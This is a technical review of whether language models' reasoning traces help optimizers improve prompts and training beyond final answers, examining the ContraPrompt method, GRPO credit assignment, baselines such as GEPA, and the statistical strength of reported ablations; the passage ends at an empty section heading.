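# Do reasoning traces carry optimization signal beyond final answers? Evidence from failed and successful attempts at the same input

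## What a reasoning trace adds to a final answer

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes between receiving a task and giving its final answer. On a mathematics problem, the trace is usually a chain of intermediate steps. When a model works as an agent, operating software or calling tools for a user, its trace also includes the actions it took and the output that came back. Engineers often call this an execution trace. An attempt, or rollout, is one complete run of a model on one input. *ContraPrompt* (Rishav, Pujari and Rastogi, 2026) represents an attempt as a trace τ followed by an answer a, and uses a scoring function s(a, y) to compare the answer with the correct one, y. Because the score does not depend on the trace, a model can get full marks despite bad reasoning, or no marks because of a slip in the last line of otherwise good reasoning.

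Models produce text with some randomness, so several attempts at the same input often end differently. A developer can use the record of those attempts to improve the system by changing the prompt (the instructions that accompany each input), the harness (the code around the model that controls what the model receives, what the system stores and which tools are available) or the weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts). An optimizer is whatever makes the change, whether a training algorithm or a second language model that reads attempts and rewrites instructions. An optimization signal is information that lets the optimizer choose a change that makes later attempts score higher.

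Answer-level feedback uses only final answers or their scores, while trace-level feedback also uses the intermediate steps. Suppose a model gives the distance to a town as 60 when the correct figure is 97. An optimizer can determine from the answer that the model was wrong and by how much. If the trace also shows that the model never converted miles to kilometres, the optimizer could add an instruction to check units. Published experiments do not all agree on whether such details improve systems in practice.

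### Three claims about written steps

The most familiar claim about reasoning traces is that writing out steps helps a model compute an answer. This is separate from the claim that traces help improve a system for other inputs, and *Trace as State* (2026) is clear evidence only for the first. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview on questions about a network written out over roughly 256,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On one type of question, the model got 31.6% exactly right on the first pass and 35.0% with a majority vote over five answers. When the prompt held the model's own earlier traces in place of the network, it got 46.2%. The traces evidently contained partial results that the final answers did not. But the gain was measured on the same questions the traces were about, and nobody had changed the prompt, harness or weights for use on other inputs.

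A separate claim is that training on reasoning steps helps. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models that operate desktop and web software. Its developers trained them to reproduce the recorded reasoning and actions of successful attempts, including about 3,000 long ones that had passed an automatic check. Over that last stage, success on a set of desktop tasks rose by 7.4, 15.0 and 10.0 percentage points in the three model sizes. These gains reflect the whole stage, including the choice of data and the extra training, and the developers did not train a second set of models on the same records without the reasoning. Such a comparison would still leave some doubt, since a model might gain from learning to work in steps even if the particular steps mattered little.

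The content of the steps in a reasoning trace may show an optimizer what to change. Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain how in *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes*. In a long agent run, a crash at step 50 may come from a bad parameter that a planning module wrote at step 5. An optimizer that sees only the failure, or only the last few steps, will tend to rewrite the instructions of the module that crashed. Chang and colleagues instead used a language model to map which modules depend on which, then followed the dependencies backward from each failure. In one experiment on an agent that proves software correct, this method attributed 12 of 25 failures to an earlier module than the one where they surfaced.

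Training results still bear on this third claim. If a model learns as much from corrupted steps as from correct ones, the content of the steps probably did not cause the improvement. A gain from training on correct steps is much weaker evidence that the content did matter.

### Why more information does not settle it

One might think the question answers itself. A trace plus an answer contains everything the answer contains, so how could an optimizer do worse with both? For an ideal learner it could not. Let Z stand for the answers and scores, T for the traces, and V for the average later score that follows from a given change. Then

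max over f of E[V(f(Z, T))] ≥ max over g of E[V(g(Z))],

where f and g are rules for choosing a change and E is the average over possible records. The inequality holds because any rule g that uses only Z is also a rule f that happens to ignore T.

This compares the best rule of each kind. An actual optimizer, such as a language model reading a transcript, is one particular rule and may not be able to ignore what it should, so adding traces can help or hurt in an experiment. A null result shows only that this optimizer extracted nothing useful from these traces, though another optimizer might.

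Plenty of evidence shows that irrelevant text hurts language models' performance. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, put the sentence "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" and measured the model's raw score for "Berlin" as the next token. The added sentence lowered the score by 1.1, and a longer one about computers lowered it by 2.3. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), even blank space lowered performance on every task, by at least 7% at 30,000 tokens and by 48% for a Llama model on one of them. Both experiments mainly used small open models that are now old, and the commercial models in the blank-space experiment lost less performance.

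Distracting text may do more harm when it resembles the question. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that models reasoned longer and scored lower when distractors were closer to the question, apparently because they treated the distractors as useful content. A failed trace closely resembles its question, so it may have the same effect. Trimming failed traces may not help much. In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), a small share of misleading documents caused most of the harm, so filtering out some of them recovered little of the lost performance.

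All of that work concerns models answering questions. There is less evidence on whether traces help when attempts are read in order to improve a prompt. Chang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method, to compare what their optimizer achieved with different portions of each trace. After optimization, the agent succeeded on 56% of tasks with the extracted causal steps, 54% with the full trace and 54% with only the step where the failure surfaced. If the ablation used the same 50 tasks as the paper's scaling experiment, two points would be one task, so the three success rates are hard to tell apart. Using the full trace instead of the single step roughly doubled the cost of an optimization run, from $2.88 to $5.93, and seems to have brought no measurable improvement. The ablation did not test the optimizer without any trace, so it cannot show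 how much the trace helped in total.

The choice of attempts also matters. *STEVE* (2026) studies prompt optimizers in which a language model criticizes outputs and then revises the prompt. One round of criticism based on failed cases improved accuracy, while one round based on correct cases sharply lowered it. The paper attributes the drop to the critic suggesting more or less random changes when there was no real fault to find.

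### Where two attempts part

Training by reinforcement shows most exactly what an answer-level signal leaves out. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes a group of attempts at one input, each attempt receives a reward r, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Training then makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. In this basic form every token in the attempt gets the same A. (*DeepSeekMath* also has a version that grades each step.) GRPO therefore adjusts the probability of the whole trace while using answer-level feedback, because the content of the steps plays no part in setting A.

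The NorthCUA developers give an example from the email program Thunderbird. The user wants the agent to switch to the Tags view, hide the Get Messages button and close the program so that the settings persist. Five of eight attempts succeeded, and the developers compare one of these with a failed attempt. In both, the agent reaches the Tags view and starts with the same five actions. In the failed attempt, it then switches off the entire header that contains the button, whereas in the successful one it opens the header's menu and unticks only the Get Messages item. Both times, the agent closes the program and reports that it has finished. An automatic check of the saved settings gives the failed attempt a reward of 0 and the successful one a reward of 1.

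The mean reward in this group is 5/8 = 0.625, and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484. Hence

- for a success, A = (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ +0.77;
- for a failure, A = (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ −1.29.

The developers state only the signs of these values. Their version of the formula divides the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight, which gives +0.72 and −1.21, and some other versions don't divide by the standard deviation. In every version, the five shared actions receive a positive value in one attempt and a negative value in the other (+0.77 and −1.29 when dividing by eight), although they were equally sound in both. The rewards show which attempt was better, but not that the two diverged at the sixth action.

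Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that this uniform credit follows from rewarding only the outcome, and they call it a failure of credit assignment. That criticism is fair for a single pair of attempts but applies less over many. They also prove that the advantages in a group sum to zero, so five successes at +0.77 balance three failures at −1.29. If all eight attempts opened with the same five actions and the successes and failures differed at the sixth, the updates would roughly cancel on the first five actions but not on the sixth. GRPO can therefore find the decisive choice by averaging over enough attempts, while a reader of the two traces could find it from one pair.

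When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, the mean equals each reward, so every advantage is zero and the input contributes nothing to training. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the single-number reward as an information bottleneck for reasons like this.

One way to locate the decisive step is to read the attempts. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model compares successful and failed attempts and proposes which segment made the difference. The procedure then runs fresh continuations from the start and the end of that segment, and gives the segment extra credit only if continuations from the end succeed more often. Another way is to sample more attempts. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) samples several attempts from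 a shared opening and excludes that opening from their part of the update, so their scores affect only the steps that came after it. Better credit placement therefore doesn't prove that an optimizer used the content of the steps.

### Comparisons an adequate test needs

A method that reads traces can improve a system even if the traces aren't the reason. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested prompt optimizers on three sets of hard questions, deliberately using wrong reference answers in some runs. They found no significant loss of accuracy from the wrong answers on any set. On two sets, asking a model to improve the prompt without any training examples also produced a gain, though learning from examples did better on one of those two. Melcer and colleagues think the optimizers mostly added general advice about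 format and method and seldom anything specific to a question. Their main comparisons had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so they could have missed a modest loss. Even so, a gain over the original prompt is clearly too weak a test of whether traces helped.

The most direct test is to give the optimizer the same attempts and scores twice, once with full traces and once with only the final answers. Experiments often change something else at the same time. *AT-AT* (2026), a method that improves an agent's tools by studying its traces, did worse without the full traces, but that variant also lacked an instruction to generalize. The result therefore cannot separate the effects of the two changes, a limitation noted in the paper.

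A test should also compare paired attempts with unpaired ones. A failed and a successful attempt at the same input share the same task and difficulty, so their differences are easier to interpret than those between a failure on one problem and a success on another. An experimenter can check whether pairing matters by also giving the optimizer equal numbers of failures and successes from different inputs. The two attempts in a pair may still differ in more than their reasoning. In *ContraPrompt*, for example, the second attempt comes after feedback on the first.

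Deleting a trace also shortens the optimizer's input, and length has its own effects. A test of the trace's content therefore needs to replace it with text of about the same length, either a trace from an unrelated problem or a corrupted version of the original. If the gain from including a trace remains after the replacement, the trace's content did not cause it.

Finally, the conditions need equal budgets. Traces are long, so using them usually raises optimizer costs, and methods that retry or restart also spend more on attempts. The answer-only condition should have the same total budget, with the option of using it for extra attempts or candidate prompts. Each condition also needs enough repeated runs. Where Melcer and colleagues could afford only five runs per condition instead of thirty, their chance of detecting a large effect in a single comparison fell to 12%.

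## ContraPrompt: prompt rules from a failed and a successful attempt

ContraPrompt is a prompt optimizer that learns from same-input pairs, each containing a failed and a successful attempt by one model at the same input. Rishav and colleagues give the traces of both attempts to a second language model, the rule extractor, and prompt it to write a general rule describing what the successful attempt did differently. ContraPrompt adds these rules to the prompt for later inputs and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

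The main tests of ContraPrompt used four benchmarks. HotPotQA contains questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. BBH has 23 kinds of puzzle that need structured reasoning, such as tracking objects through a series of swaps. The task in GDPR-Bench is to identify which rules of European privacy law a piece of Android code violates.

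### How often a retry succeeds

ContraPrompt needs inputs on which the model first fails and then does better. The retry success rate is the share of first-attempt failures that a later attempt gets right. Rishav and colleagues define it as

ρ = P(s(a⁺, y) > s(a⁻, y) | the first attempt failed),

where a⁺ and a⁻ are the answers of the better and the worse attempt, y is the correct answer and s is the score. Taken literally, the formula counts any rise in score, even one that leaves the answer mostly wrong. The rates were about 37% on HotPotQA, 25% on GDPR-Bench, 24% on GPQA Diamond and 20% on BBH.

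Rishav and colleagues interpret rates of this size as a gap between capability and application, where the model can reason correctly but does not do so reliably. That inference is weak for GPQA, where the observed rate is 24%. A model guessing at random among four options would succeed 25% of the time with one retry and 1 − (3/4)² ≈ 44% of the time with two. Some of the successful GPQA traces may therefore end in lucky guesses, and rules extracted by comparing them with failed traces would be based on differences that had nothing to do with the result.

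### From two traces to a rule

In each round of optimization, the model gets up to three attempts at every training input. On the first attempt it receives only the base prompt and the input. After a failure, the program adds feedback and the model tries again. If the failed answer scored below 0.3, the feedback is just a note that the answer was incorrect and a request to think more carefully. For higher scores, it also includes the type of error.

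All attempts run at temperature 1.0, which leaves considerable randomness in the choice of each word. At lower temperatures, retries tend to repeat the failed reasoning with small changes in wording, so the extractor has little to compare.

For each input, the program then subtracts the lowest score among the attempts from the highest, Δ = c⁺ − c⁻. It discards the input if Δ is below 0.02 and ranks the remaining pairs by Δ. "Failed" and "successful" are therefore relative. On a benchmark with partial credit, attempts that scored 0.10 and 0.15 would form a valid pair, although both answers are poor. The better attempt also doesn't have to be the later one.

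The rule extractor reads both complete traces and the feedback. It is instructed to focus on the change in reasoning, not on the feedback, and to write a rule in a fixed form that gives an input pattern, the strategy to use for it, and the reason.

Rishav and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of attempts from HotPotQA. In the failed attempt, the model combined its inferences without establishing which paragraph supported each fact. In the successful one, it first attributed each fact to a paragraph. The extractor identified this attribution as the step the retry had added. When a question needs facts from several paragraphs, the resulting rule requires the model to state which paragraph provides each one before combining them. The extractor's rules for other benchmarks also specify concrete steps, such as keeping an ordered list of objects and updating it after every swap (BBH), or checking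 the units and order of magnitude of an intermediate result (GPQA).

These are sensible instructions, and more useful than general advice to be thorough. But one pair cannot establish that the added step caused the success, because two samples at temperature 1.0 differ in many ways and the extractor picks out one difference. Rerunning the model on the failed input with only the new rule added would test this more directly. ContraPrompt instead scores all the rules together, so a rule based on an irrelevant difference can survive if the others help enough.

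### What happens to the rules

Inputs on which every attempt fails equally badly produce no pair. ContraPrompt groups these inputs by type of error and uses a language model to look for a pattern in each group. The resulting rules describe what is missing from the model's attempts, but there is no successful trace to show what it should do instead. When Rishav and colleagues removed this component, scores fell by 4% on average.

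A long list of rules can do harm because many of them will not apply to a given input, so ContraPrompt has a language model sort the rules into a tree with at most two levels. Some rules always apply, and the others sit in branches, each with a condition that the program can check from the input alone, such as whether it is a yes-or-no question. The model then receives only the rules that match its input. Replacing the tree with a flat list lowered scores by 6% on average, so part of ContraPrompt's performance comes from how it delivers the rules, regardless of their source.

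Rishav and colleagues print only part of the HotPotQA tree, and that part does not include the rule about naming paragraphs. Under the four rules it does include, the model should give the exact answer without an introduction, match the level of detail in the question, answer yes-or-no questions with one word, and leave dates out of answers to chronological comparisons. All four concern the final answer. Rishav and colleagues acknowledge that some rules correct formatting rather than reasoning, but they do not report how many rules are of each kind.

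Formatting matters a great deal on HotPotQA because of how the benchmark scores answers. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave). If the correct answer is "Paris" and the model writes "It was Paris", precision is 1/3 and recall is 1, so

F1 = 2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5.

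Rishav and colleagues list a threshold of 0.6 for HotPotQA. If scores below that count as failures, this attempt fails despite naming the right city, and a retry can succeed by dropping two words. Some of the 37% of failures that the model repaired may be like this. An optimizer could learn to remove extra words by seeing only the answers and scores.

At the end of each round, the program adds the tree to the prompt, scores the new prompt and saves it if it is the best so far. It stops after 15 rounds, or earlier if three in a row bring no improvement. It is unclear which inputs are used for scoring, because the paper mentions validation on held-out examples but its pseudocode uses the training inputs that produced the rules. Selecting prompts on those inputs would favour rules that fit them too closely, but it would not inflate the reported results, which come from separate test inputs.

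In the pseudocode, every round also starts again from the original prompt, so later rounds collect more pairs of the same kind rather than focusing on the failures that remain after the first rules are added.

### GEPA and preference training

The main baseline is GEPA (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025), another prompt optimizer in which a language model reads traces. GEPA keeps a pool of candidate prompts. At each step it picks one and runs it on a small batch of training inputs. A language model uses the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages, to diagnose the failures and revise the prompt. If the revised prompt scores higher on the same batch, it joins the pool.

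GEPA chooses which prompt to revise from those that achieve the top score on at least one input in a separate selection set, favouring those that lead on more inputs. This keeps the search from using all its attempts on one early leader, as could happen if it always revised the prompt with the best average. GEPA is a serious baseline. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues with the small open model Qwen3 8B, it raised the average score over six tasks from 45.23 to 54.85. Training the weights with GRPO reached 48.91 and used 24,000 attempts per task, compared with at most about 7,000 for GEPA.

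ContraPrompt gives its extractor two attempts at the same input. GEPA's batch may well include both failures and successes, but they come from different inputs. Because both methods use full traces, outperforming GEPA cannot show that traces add anything beyond final answers. Only ContraPrompt's answer-only variant provides evidence on that question. The improvement also cannot be attributed to the pairing alone, because ContraPrompt also has the tree, the retries and the grouped failure analysis.

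Rishav and colleagues also contrast ContraPrompt with direct preference optimization, which trains a model's weights to favour a preferred response over a rejected one. Their claim that such training compares only final outputs is too broad. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), both responses in a pair contain reasoning steps as well as an answer, and the correctness of the answer determines which response is preferred. The remaining difference is that preference training changes the probability of the whole text, whereas ContraPrompt has a model describe how the two attempts differ in words that people can read and other prompts can reuse.

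An older method, *ExpeL* (2023), already has an agent compare a failed and a successful attempt at the same task and write down general insights for later tasks. ContraPrompt's main contributions are therefore the tree of conditional rules and the experiments on whether the comparison helps.

### Results on the four benchmarks

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, attempted the tasks, and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the rules and built the tree. GPQA, BBH and HotPotQA each had 50 training and 50 validation inputs, and GDPR-Bench had 100 of each. In the results below, the plain prompt is only an instruction to reason step by step.

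| Benchmark | Measure | Test inputs | Plain prompt | GEPA | ContraPrompt | Retry success rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HotPotQA | Token F1 | 200 | 25.02 | 39.77 | 48.06 | 37% |
| BBH | Exact match | 540 | 26.11 | 87.59 | 88.33 | 20% |
| GPQA Diamond | Accuracy | 98 | 63.27 | 67.35 | 74.49 | 24% |
| GDPR-Bench | Macro F1 | 687 | 10.12 | 12.15 | 14.36 | 25% |

ContraPrompt has the best score in every row, but the gains over the plain prompt are hard to interpret. On BBH, both optimizers added more than 60 points. It seems unlikely that better instructions raised the share of puzzles the model could solve from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. Exact match gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong form, so formatting probably accounts for much of the increase. GEPA achieved almost all of the same increase without same-input pairs.

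The HotPotQA scores are also lower than the 62.33 that Agrawal and colleagues reached with a weaker model, but the two results are not comparable. Agrawal and colleagues optimized a system of four modules, each with its own prompt, while Rishav and colleagues restricted every method to a single model call with one prompt.

The restriction makes the paper's own comparison fairer, but the paper does not give GEPA's budget on these four benchmarks or name the model that revised GEPA's prompts. With 50 training inputs, ContraPrompt can use up to 150 attempts per round and another 50 to score the new prompt, or up to 3,000 over 15 rounds. If GEPA had fewer attempts or a weaker model to revise its prompts, that could explain some of the difference.

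The number of pairs behind these results must have been small. Rishav and colleagues write that retry loops produce thousands of pairs, but 50 inputs can yield at most 50 per round. The plain prompt fails on about 37% of GPQA questions, or about 18 of 50 training questions. At a retry success rate of 24%, about four of those would give the extractor a successful trace. Four pairs might be enough for a few useful rules, but they are a weak basis for general instructions about graduate-level science.

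### How strong the evidence is

GPQA has the second-largest gain in points and the smallest test set. ContraPrompt got 73 of the 98 questions right and GEPA got 66, so the whole gain is seven questions. Treating the two scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.745 × 0.255 / 98 + 0.673 × 0.327 / 98) ≈ 0.065,

or about 6.5 percentage points. The gain of 7.1 points is only 1.1 standard errors, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −6 to +20.

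This calculation may be too pessimistic, because both methods answered the same questions. A paired test counts only the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong. If those split 8 to 1 in ContraPrompt's favour, the result would pass the usual 5% threshold (p ≈ 0.04). If they split 9 to 2, it would not (p ≈ 0.07), and adding more questions equally to both sides would weaken it further. At temperature 1.0, two runs of the same prompt could easily disagree on more than nine of 98 difficult questions. Rishav and colleagues do not report the split.

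The evidence is better on HotPotQA. Token F1 lies between 0 and 1, so with 200 questions the standard error of the difference is at most about 4.9 points. The 8.3-point gain is therefore at least 1.7 standard errors, and probably somewhat more. The BBH gain is four questions out of 540, or 0.7 points with a standard error of 2.0, which is indistinguishable from zero. The published GDPR-Bench score is not enough to calculate a standard error. Its metric, macro F1, gives every type of violation equal weight, so a few cases of a rare type can noticeably change the average.

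This analysis accounts only for chance in the selection of test questions. The optimizers are also random, and a second run would write different rules, but Rishav and colleagues report only one score for each method and benchmark. All four differences favour ContraPrompt, which would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to favour either method. A modest advantage over GEPA seems more likely than not, with most of the support coming from HotPotQA.

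Rishav and colleagues also point out that ContraPrompt's gains over GEPA are larger on benchmarks with higher retry success rates. HotPotQA has the highest retry success rate (37%) and the largest relative gain (20.8%), followed by GDPR-Bench (25% and 18.2%), GPQA (24% and 10.6%) and BBH (20% and 0.85%). The researchers call the pattern suggestive and do not calculate a correlation from the four points.

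The evidence may be weaker still, because the order no longer matches when gains are measured in percentage points. The gain on GPQA is 7.14 points, much larger than the 2.21 on GDPR-Bench. Relative gains look large on GDPR-Bench because GEPA scores only 12.15 there, and they have to be small on BBH, where a perfect score would be just 14% above GEPA's. ContraPrompt closed 22% of the gap between GEPA's score and a perfect score on GPQA, the largest share of the four, and under 3% on GDPR-Bench, the smallest. It is reasonable to expect more repaired failures to produce more useful rules, but these four benchmarks hardly test the idea.

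### Financial labels and mathematical functions

Rishav and colleagues also tried the method on FiNER-139, where the model labels numbers in company filings with one of 139 accounting tags. Many tags are easy to confuse, such as the one for the amount a company has drawn from a line of credit and the one for the maximum it could draw. DeepSeek-V3.1 both attempted the task and extracted the rules, so here the rules did not come from a stronger model. The experiment used 1,000 training, 500 validation and 441 test examples.

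Accuracy was 67.17% with the plain prompt, 73.0% with GEPA and 74.94% with ContraPrompt. ContraPrompt finished in one round of about 12 minutes and produced 79 rules. Of these, 14 applied to every input, and the other 65 were divided among 11 branches for subjects such as debt, leases and taxes. If each test example counts once, ContraPrompt's 1.9-point lead over GEPA has a standard error of about 3 points.

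*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests a method, ACE, that builds up a long set of notes from one training sample at a time, without pairing a failed and a successful attempt. With the same model and benchmark as ContraPrompt, the plain prompt scored 70.7%, GEPA 73.5% and ACE 78.3%. Rishav and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3.1 to match this setup but leave ACE's score out of their comparison. ACE gained 7.6 points over its plain prompt and ContraPrompt gained 7.8 over its own, so pairing attempts at the same input does not seem necessary for a gain of that size. The two papers' plain-prompt scores differ by 3.5 points, which is more than ContraPrompt's lead over GEPA.

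FiNER-139 is not a demanding test of reasoning traces, because an optimizer could derive the rule that distinguishes drawn credit from available credit using only the filing, the wrong tag and the right tag.

The last experiment involves no reasoning traces. Rishav and colleagues had language models write programs to search for the lowest value of each of 53 mathematical functions. Here, a pair is the best and worst evaluation in a round, and the extractor uses it to describe the function, for example where its low values cluster. The baseline was the version of GEPA from *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which extended GEPA from prompts to code and other text. That paper presents its own results on such functions as preliminary.

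With 2,000 evaluations per function for each method, ContraPrompt won on 11 functions, tied on 41 and lost on one. An 11-to-1 split is very unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.006), and this is statistically the clearest result in the paper. It supports the general idea of contrasting good and bad results, but the methods also used different models. ContraPrompt used Haiku to write programs and Sonnet to extract rules, while GEPA used Sonnet for everything. On the function ContraPrompt lost, its rules identified the right region, but the program searched too little within it. Rishav and colleagues suggest that GEPA did better there because its model had the coordinates of every earlier trial, whereas ContraPrompt had condensed them into a few written rules.

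## ContraPrompt's answer-only ablation

The comparison with GEPA does not show whether traces add anything beyond final answers. To test this, Rishav and colleagues ran an ablation in which the rule extractor received only the final answers of the two attempts. They also report three other ablations, each changing one part of the full system.

| Change to ContraPrompt | What the optimizer still has | Average relative drop |
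|---|---|---:|
| No retries and no same-input pairs | Rules from failures only | 16% |
| Extractor sees final answers without traces | Pairs of answers | 16% |
| Flat list instead of the tree | All the rules, in every prompt | 6% |
| No grouped analysis of failures | Rules from pairs only | 4% |

ContraPrompt concludes from the two 16% drops that the intermediate reasoning carries the signal and that the pairing alone does not. The ablation gives some support to the claim about reasoning, but the claim about pairing does not follow from these numbers.

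### What the averages contain

For each benchmark, Rishav and colleagues divide the lost points by the full system's score. They then take the mean over the four benchmarks:

average drop = (1/4) × Σ (full score − ablated score) / full score.

ContraPrompt reports a separate figure for only one benchmark and one ablation. Removing retries and pairs lowered token F1 on HotPotQA by 13.8 points, the largest loss of the four benchmarks. The full system scored 48.06, so the relative drop is 13.8 / 48.06 ≈ 29%. For the mean drop to be 16%, the four drops must add up to 64%, which leaves about 35% for the other three benchmarks, or about 12% each on average.

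Those three losses could be very uneven. A loss of 1.4 points on GDPR-Bench is a 10% drop because the full score there is only 14.36, while BBH would have to lose almost nine points for the same relative drop. If GDPR-Bench fell back to its plain-prompt score, its relative drop would be 30%, and GPQA and BBH would need to lose only about 3% each, which on GPQA is about two questions.

ContraPrompt reports no per-benchmark figures for the answer-only variant. This is a serious gap because final answers contain very different amounts of information on different benchmarks. On GPQA, the answer is one of four options. A pair of answers might show that B was wrong and C was right, which tells the extractor almost nothing unless it can solve the problem itself. A HotPotQA answer is a short phrase, so comparing two answers can reveal a wrong name or an unwanted extra clause. The 16% average loss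 could come mostly from benchmarks whose answers contain little information, with a much smaller loss on HotPotQA.

Chance in the choice of test questions probably doesn't explain a drop of this size. If the scores are treated as independent samples, HotPotQA, GPQA and BBH together contribute a standard error of at most about 3.4 percentage points to the four-benchmark average, and GDPR-Bench would add an unknown amount. A similar error applies when comparing the two ablations, so a true gap of five or six points between them could easily go unnoticed, and their matching figures don't establish that they perform equally well.

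Rishav and colleagues report no spread over repeated runs of the optimizer for either the ablation or the main scores. They ran all four benchmarks on the same model family, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They used another model for the financial labels but report no ablation there.

### Trace and pairing together

The ablations involve two factors, the trace and the pairing, so a complete experiment would have four conditions. In this table, the full system's average performance is set to 100.

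| | Failed and successful attempt at the same input | No same-input pair |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 100 | No clean test (about 84 without retries or pairs) |
| Final answers only | About 84 | Not tested |

The results fit a simple account in which the extractor needs both pairs and traces, because it can identify what changed between two attempts only by reading the steps of both. Rishav and colleagues instead conclude that pairs alone did not help, since the answer-only variant had pairs and did no better than a system without them. But the same comparison equally supports the conclusion that traces alone did not help, since the system without pairs did no better than the answer-only variant.

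The condition with traces but no pairs is also not a fair test of pairing, because the researchers removed the retries along with the pairs, and so lost the successful traces that retries produce. A fair test would keep the same traces but pair each failure with a success from a different input.

Two similar systems provide indirect evidence of how useful a single trace is. *CORE* (Nasvytis, Han and colleagues, 2026) also has a model compare a failed trace with a successful one and write short pieces of advice, although the successful trace may come from a similar problem. It keeps a piece of advice only if the model then solves the failed problem using it. On four kinds of puzzle, with ten training problems each, accuracy rose by 26.8 percentage points with the comparison, 23.4 with failed traces only and 20.3 with successful traces only.

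If the reduced versions varied between training runs as much as the full method did, the standard error of these differences is roughly 1.9 points. The full method's 6.5-point advantage over successful traces alone is then fairly clear, while its 3.4-point advantage over failed traces alone is less certain.

The second system, *SkillGrad* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026), revises a package of written instructions for an agent that edits spreadsheets. When a task that used to fail succeeds, a model compares the new trace with the old one. When the system used only failed traces, without these comparisons, accuracy on 120 test tasks fell from 72.5% to 68.3%. The difference is five tasks from one training seed, so it is weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with the first system's result.

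Keeping only failed traces lowered CORE's score by about 5% and SkillGrad's by about 6% in relative terms, compared with 16% for ContraPrompt without pairs. One likely reason is that CORE and SkillGrad still had a model diagnose failed traces one at a time, whereas ContraPrompt fell back on looking for patterns in groups of failures. A version of ContraPrompt that read single traces closely might therefore score well above 84. If it did, Rishav and colleagues would be largely right that the trace matters more than the pairing, even though their ablation doesn't establish it. Neither CORE nor SkillGrad has an answer-only condition that could settle this.

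### Feedback before the successful attempt

Because ContraPrompt retries after an error message, the successful trace may contain a reaction to that message, such as rechecking a paragraph that the model would otherwise have trusted. The extractor could turn this reaction into a rule, even though later inputs will not come with an error message. The rule might still help, but it would not describe a better strategy that the model found on its own.

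Some of what the traces added may therefore have been a record of how the model used the feedback. The full extractor also reads the feedback itself, so if the answer-only extractor received only final answers, the ablation removed the feedback along with the traces, and the 16% drop reflects the loss of both.

Rishav and colleagues call the feedback a second uncontrolled factor. They instruct the extractor to focus on changes in reasoning, but accept that this only approximately separates those changes from the feedback. They propose retrying without feedback at temperature 1.0 and comparing the resulting differences in reasoning.

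Retries of this kind should still produce plenty of successes. Potamitis (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, found that simply retrying after a wrong answer often outperformed more elaborate methods that used written feedback. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran a more controlled test on 378 short programming tasks, allowing up to eight retries after each failure. One condition sampled a new program from the original prompt. A second showed the model its failed program and said only that it was wrong, and a third added the test output.

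With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fresh sampling solved 74.9% of tasks and each of the other two conditions solved 68.8%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the three results were 82.0%, 80.2% and 81.0%, too close to distinguish. The test output gave no measurable benefit over the bare notice at any model size. Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, because models that saw their failed program often wrote nearly the same one again. These were small models, and the harm shrank as their first attempts improved, so Claude Haiku 4.5 may well behave differently.

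Fresh sampling would remove feedback from ContraPrompt's comparison, but two independent attempts may differ in many more ways unrelated to success. This would make it harder for the extractor to find the difference that mattered.

### Rules about the form of the answer

Rishav and colleagues write that each rule from a pair describes a reasoning step in the successful trace that is missing from the failed one. The four printed HotPotQA rules about the final answer don't fit that description, and an extractor could have learned them without the traces.

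A rule of this kind can raise scores substantially on HotPotQA. In *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization*, Koh, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave a model groups of failures and successes from different questions and asked it to improve the prompt. The edit they accepted amounts to one instruction, to return only the exact short answer found in the source text. It raised exact-match accuracy on 500 test questions from 51.4% to 60.4%, correcting 54 answers and making nine correct ones wrong. ContraPrompt gained 23 points of token F1 over the plain prompt on HotPotQA. The models and measures differ, so the two gains are not directly comparable, but formatting probably accounts for a substantial part of ContraPrompt's gain.

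This makes the ablation harder to explain. If format rules produced much of the gain, an extractor that saw pairs of answers should have found those rules and kept that part of the gain. There are several ways to reconcile the two:

- The grouped analysis of failures may find the same format rules, so that every variant has them and the traces account for the remaining difference.
- The answer-only variant may have lost little on HotPotQA and more on the other benchmarks.
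- The extractor's instructions ask for a change in reasoning, and they may work badly when there is no reasoning to read.

The third possibility would bias the ablation against answers. A proper answer-only extractor needs instructions written for answers, such as asking it to compare their content, level of detail and format. Rishav and colleagues do not say whether they rewrote the instructions. Their result is good evidence that this answer-only extractor was not enough on these benchmarks, but weaker evidence about what an optimizer could learn from answers in general.

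### A follow-up on programming tasks

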